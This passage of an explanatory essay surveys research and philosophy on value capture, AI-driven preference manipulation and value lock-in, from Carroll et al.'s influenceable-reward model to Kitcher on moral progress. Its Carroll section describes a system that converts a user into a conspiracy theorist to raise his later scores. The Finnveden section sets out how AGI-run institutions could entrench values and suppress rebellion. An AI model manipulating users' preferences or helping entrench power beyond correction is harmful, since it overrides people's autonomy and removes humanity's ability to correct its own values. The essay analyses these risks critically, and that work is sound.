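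Nguyen thinks that people whose values have been captured have handed over part of their autonomy, namely the continuing work of deciding exactly what they care about. Institutions design scores that are easy to collect and compare across thousands of people, but they leave out whatever is hard to count. A person who adopts such a score as her own value gets a clear goal, but it fits the institution's needs better than it fits her life.

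Keeping score is often sensible. A diabetic who watches her blood sugar closely has not had her values captured, because she knows what the number is for and would ignore a faulty meter. The music student could test herself by asking whether she would still want the points if they no longer matched anything she heard. Value capture is usually reversible. The student can delete the app, though by then she may have to rediscover what she wanted from music.

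### Freezing preferences and steering them

An app that awards points has a fixed rule. A system that learns from its users can change what they want and then take the new preference as its guide. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of such systems. Researchers usually model an AI system's task with a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well:

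$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

*S* is the set of situations and *A* the set of actions. *Θ* is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in, which cover her preferences, beliefs and emotions. *R*_θ is how she would score a step while in state *θ*. The rule *T* gives the probability of each next situation and each next cognitive state, so an action can change both the world and the standard she judges it by.

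In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores being shown one at −100. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores the next one at 100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0, and that the designers want to maximise the total of the scores Bob gives at the time. Over *H* steps, showing him a theory every time yields

$$-100 + 100(H-1)$$

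This comes to 0 over two steps and 100 over three, and it keeps growing. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him, although he did not want to be converted at the start.

The designers could instead score everything by the preferences Bob had when they first measured them. If he was not yet a conspiracy theorist, the system would not try to make him one. But if he already was, it would keep him that way, and would draw him back in if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Measuring his preferences again later might not help, because he would still express the same ones.

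A system that scores outcomes by a person's original preferences can even push the person away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he was living it. A system that scored outcomes by that ambition would urge him to become a poet and to remain one, however miserable he became.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find that each one either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if, in every cognitive state the person could reach, she would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, this prevents the system from acting at all. It would also stop an assistant from suggesting Bruckner to the music student if she scores an hour of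 Bruckner below zero today. Designers who want to help people change therefore have to decide which changes are improvements, and they may be wrong.

As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the reward functions in their model cannot directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. Scoring such changes would help to distinguish Bob from the student, because she wants her preferences to change in a certain direction, while Bob, before his conversion, wants his to stay as they are. An assistant that took account of this could play the student the Bruckner and leave Bob alone. It still could not rule out the button-sorting pill, since someone might ask for that too.

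### Lock-in across generations

A society can stay locked into mistaken values for longer than a person can, because it can pass them on to new generations. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes both extinction and a bad social order that nobody could ever escape. Ord distinguishes such orders by who wants them. In some, nearly everyone wants change but cannot coordinate. In others, a small group imposes its will on the rest. People might also want the order they live in because they fail to see what is wrong with it, such as a form of injustice that the whole society never recognizes. This kind is the hardest to notice from inside, for the same reason that the button sorter is content. Ord recommends that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect for a long time before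 doing anything irreversible.

William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that lock-in would probably preserve serious moral errors. If the values of a few centuries ago had become permanent, slavery would still be legal and women would still be subject to their husbands. People at the time were often as confident as people are now, so present confidence is poor evidence that this generation has got everything right. He also cites ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Qin and Han dynasties unified the country. Confucianism then became the official doctrine and held a leading place for about two thousand years. This case shows that a political victory can settle which values survive. It is weaker evidence that values can stay fixed, because Confucian thought changed a good deal over those centuries.

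MacAskill wants societies to keep exploring, with free speech, open migration and a variety of political experiments. He sees a paradox here, because a society may have to entrench some rules, such as the protection of free debate, to prevent anyone from entrenching everything else. Ord's period of reflection raises the same problem, since somebody would have to stop the impatient from acting before it ended.

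Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), argue that advanced AI would remove many of the things that have made values change. By "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) they mean AI that can do the work people do. Their argument has roughly three steps:

1. A digital system can store a detailed set of values without loss, by keeping many copies and correcting any errors that creep in.
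2. AI systems that hold those values could interpret them in new cases and run the institutions that enforce them. People could check these systems against stored originals, so they would not have to drift as officials do.
3. If such an institution also had unrivalled economic and military power, it could prevent rebellion and survive most natural disasters.

They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim this would be technically possible, but do not say that anyone will do it.

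*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a later piece from the research organisation Forethought, compares a constitution enforced by AGI to one under which the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton have the final say in disputes. It also points out that entrenched values have always weakened as new generations replaced old ones, and that digital minds need not age. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* makes the stronger claim that events with extremely lasting effects, including AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power, are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive. If so, people who care about the distant future should not work only on preventing extinction.

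A sceptic can reply that the third step assumes most of what is in dispute. When several powers compete, each has to adapt to the others, and one that refuses to change may lose. Groups that outlive their members still split, merge and reinterpret their founding ideas. Finnveden and his co-authors can accept this, since they claim only that a power without rivals could achieve lock-in, but then whether lock-in happens depends on whether any power ends up without rivals.

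Perfect storage keeps a set of values from decaying, but it doesn't determine how they apply to things their authors never imagined. Before Madison's ghost can rule on a case about the internet, someone has to explain the internet to him. If he can learn enough to rule well, he may also learn something that changes his mind about free speech. The enforcers could restore him from the original copy after every case, but then his rulings would depend heavily on who briefed him.

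The argument that values could be locked in for a long time seems stronger than the argument that they probably will be. Feasibility rests on familiar facts about copying and error correction, though it also assumes machines more capable than people. To judge how likely lock-in is, we have to forecast who will gain power and what they will want to do with it, and past empires offer only loose parallels.

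### A loop between chatbots and their users

Lock-in might also happen without a dictator. Developers train language models on what people write, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and developers train the next models on what those people then write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The paper tests the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

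In the model, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 users all estimate the same quantity, such as the average depth of a lake. Each user keeps taking measurements, which are noisy but right on average. The adviser combines the users' opinions, giving each one weight *λ*₁, and announces the result. Each user then adds the announcement to her own evidence with weight *λ*₂. Her one mistake is to treat the adviser as an independent source. The announcement already includes her opinion, so she counts her own evidence twice, and the adviser picks up her inflated opinion in the next round.

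What happens depends on the product

$$g = (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of a piece of evidence by roughly *g*. If *g* is 0.5, one measurement ends up counting as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 measurements. The users become overconfident, but their estimates still approach the truth because they overcount old and new evidence alike. If *g* is greater than 1, evidence gains weight with each trip. The earliest measurements have made the most trips, so any errors in them outweigh all later evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then fails to converge on the truth, with probability 1. All 15 simulated runs with *g* at 1.1 settled on a false value. With 100 users, having both weights above 0.1 is enough to cause this failure, though people may well trust each opinion less as the group gets larger.

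The proof shows how mutual trust can turn small errors into firm convictions. But it assumes that users never notice the double counting, and Qiu and colleagues grant that fact-checking and independent sources of AI knowledge would counteract this effect. It also concerns a quantity with a true value that people can measure, such as the depth of a lake. A society's values have no obvious counterpart to such a quantity, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy.

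Qiu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulate 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model also played an expert authority, which got its opinions from the group. On each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group drifted towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In a run on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them were close to 0.9. Since the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, the simulation illustrates the hypothesis more than it tests it. It also leaves out some things real people do, such as arguing with their friends and losing interest in experts.

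The real conversations come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 exchanges between 167,062 users and a site that gave access to ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to extract the concepts people mentioned, and arranged more than five million of them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad themes near the root. They concentrated on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they compared pairs of concepts. For a single pair, the score is

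$$D = \frac{\log(\text{size of the smallest branch containing both})}{\log(\text{size of the whole tree})}$$

In a tree of a million concepts, two that share a branch of a thousand score 3/6 = 0.5. Unrelated concepts score 1.

| Prediction | Result for value-laden concepts, on the main measure |
|---|---|
| Diversity falls over time | It fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users |
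| The trend turns down when a new version arrives | It did so at all three switches they could examine |
| The same holds for individual heavy users | The estimate was negative but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07) |

The second result is the most interesting. Most other influences on what people talk about change gradually, so a sharp bend at the date of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it. But there were only three switches, and some of the other measures of diversity gave weaker or contrary results for the last one. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users, all six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might simply be better at certain tasks, so people use it for those.

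Even a well-established drop would show only that people were bringing a narrower range of moral subjects to a chatbot. They might still disagree about those subjects as much as before, and someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may be talking to her priest instead. To detect lock-in, researchers would have to measure what people value and test whether good reasons had become less likely to change their minds. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots are well placed to run.

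### The Specification Trap

If feedback from users can entrench their errors, developers might prefer to settle an AI system's values in advance. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that this cannot be enough once systems become very capable and act on their own. The paper, which first appeared in 2025, combines three older philosophical problems:

- David Hume held that no set of facts entails a conclusion about what ought to be. Records of what people chose do not show whether they chose well, or even whether they acted on principle or on a whim.
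- Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Any single scoring rule must therefore misrepresent some conflicts between them.
- A capable system changes the world for which its designers wrote the rules. A rule that requires "transparency" may be clear until a system can produce lucid explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. The word then covers two different things, and the rule doesn't say which of them matters.

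Spizzirri argues that the usual remedy for each problem runs into another. A designer who cannot reduce liberty and safety to one number might keep them as separate goals, but then she has to decide how much each should count, and she cannot work that out from data about past choices. Even if she finds acceptable weights, the goals may change in meaning as people use the system. These problems trap her at "closure", the point at which a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. Spizzirri accepts fixed rules for limited tools under outside supervision, and does not claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail.

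The third problem is a good reason for keeping a specification open, but the other two seem to count against open specifications as much as closed ones. Revision helps people correct particular mistakes, but it doesn't solve Hume's problem or Berlin's. A designer who updates the rules every month still learns only what people chose that month, which doesn't let her derive an "ought" from an "is". A judge who keeps an open mind must still decide between liberty and safety, and if the system has no common measure for them, she has none either.

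Values that are open to revision can also become worse. Bob's preferences were open, and the system revised them. Anyone who can influence how values are revised, whether a company, a government or an organised group of users, can install the values that suit them. Spizzirri leaves it as an empirical question whether an open approach can work.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a society is 80% confident that its present values are sound. If it locks them in, it has an 80% chance of living by sound values. If it stays open, let *r* be the chance that it would correct unsound values and *c* the chance that someone would talk it out of sound ones. Its chance of ending up with sound values is

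$$0.8(1-c) + 0.2r$$

This is better than 0.8 if the risk of corruption, *c*, is less than a quarter of the chance of correction, *r*. If the society has an even chance of correcting its errors, it can tolerate a risk of corruption of up to 12.5%. If it were 99% confident in its values, it could tolerate only about 0.5%. At 100%, any risk counts in favour of lock-in, which is the position of the trading program. A society that thinks it may be wrong should therefore look for ways of revising its values that are more likely to correct than corrupt them.

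### Progress without a destination

Telling which changes in values are corrections seems to require a measure, and a society that had a complete measure could simply lock it in. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Moral Progress* (2021), tries to do without a fixed measure by thinking of progress as movement away from a problem. For example, a plumber can tell that a kitchen is better once the pipe has stopped leaking, even if she has no idea what a perfect kitchen would be like.

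In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher describes morality as a social technology that people invented because their sympathy for one another is limited. He thinks it has no preset goal and that people will keep developing it for as long as they exist. He rejects the view that moral progress consists in discovering truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. His main examples of progress are the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. He thinks the first two in particular came far more slowly than they needed to.

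Kitcher sets out a method he calls democratic contractualism. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists its eleven principles, which work roughly as follows. A situation calls for attention if some people resent that accepted morality permits it. If the complaint is urgent, it should lead to a conversation that represents everyone affected, uses the best available information and requires participants to engage with one another sympathetically. A change is justified if such a conversation would endorse it, and progressive if it would survive an endless series of such conversations.

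The last condition differs from lock-in, although both involve values that last. A progressive change lasts because people keep re-examining it and finding it justified, whereas under lock-in nobody can effectively reopen the question. A society can never confirm that a change meets this condition, but it can find out whether the latest challenge to the change was considered fairly.

People who have adapted their preferences to their circumstances may not complain, so a town can keep girls out of school without anyone voicing resentment. Kitcher's tenth principle therefore requires societies to review from time to time, even when nobody objects, whether they are right to limit what certain groups may aspire to be. Such reviews are also the best protection against a bad social order that its own members want. They work only if the reviewers can imagine the girls as scholars, which may be why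 outsiders and eccentrics are so useful to a society.

Kellogg doubts that conversation contributes as much to moral progress as Kitcher thinks. He opens his review with a line from a documentary about women's suffrage: "They didn't give us the vote. We took it." When Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis in 1872, officials refused, and the nine men of the Supreme Court later sided with them. American women did not get a constitutional right to vote until 1920, after decades of campaigning and a war that brought many of them into jobs men said they could not do. One commentator in Kitcher's book writes that much moral progress has been a matter of power, some of which the oppressed eventually seized.

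Kitcher can reply that his method describes how such changes ought to happen, and that it would correct errors like the suffragists' long exclusion. This is fair, but a method that depends on inviting everyone gives little help to people whom the powerful refuse to invite. Kellogg thinks conflict can change people's habits and even the terms of a dispute. He cites Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who helped patients to die and went to prison for homicide in 1999. The arguments at his trial were about whether such a death was suicide or homicide. Many places have since allowed assisted death under set conditions, and the debate is now largely about those conditions.

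Conflict can also bring worse values to power, so a victory in conflict is no more reliable a sign that a change was good than the fact that the change has lasted. But conflict can force people to consider views they would otherwise ignore, so a society that wants room for better values needs both fair conversations and ways for excluded people to make others listen, such as strikes, lawsuits and a free press. It can also put expiry dates on important laws, so that someone has to defend them again, and let communities live differently enough to learn from one another. People can do all this without agreeing on what the best society would be like.

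Kitcher wants these conversations to include people who are not yet born, and told Justice Everywhere that Emmanuel Macron's citizens' convention on climate in France was a good start. A delegate who speaks for people born in 2100 is somewhat like the music student, because she has to guess at values she doesn't share and may not be able to imagine. She will often guess wrong, but she can still object to decisions that those people couldn't undo.
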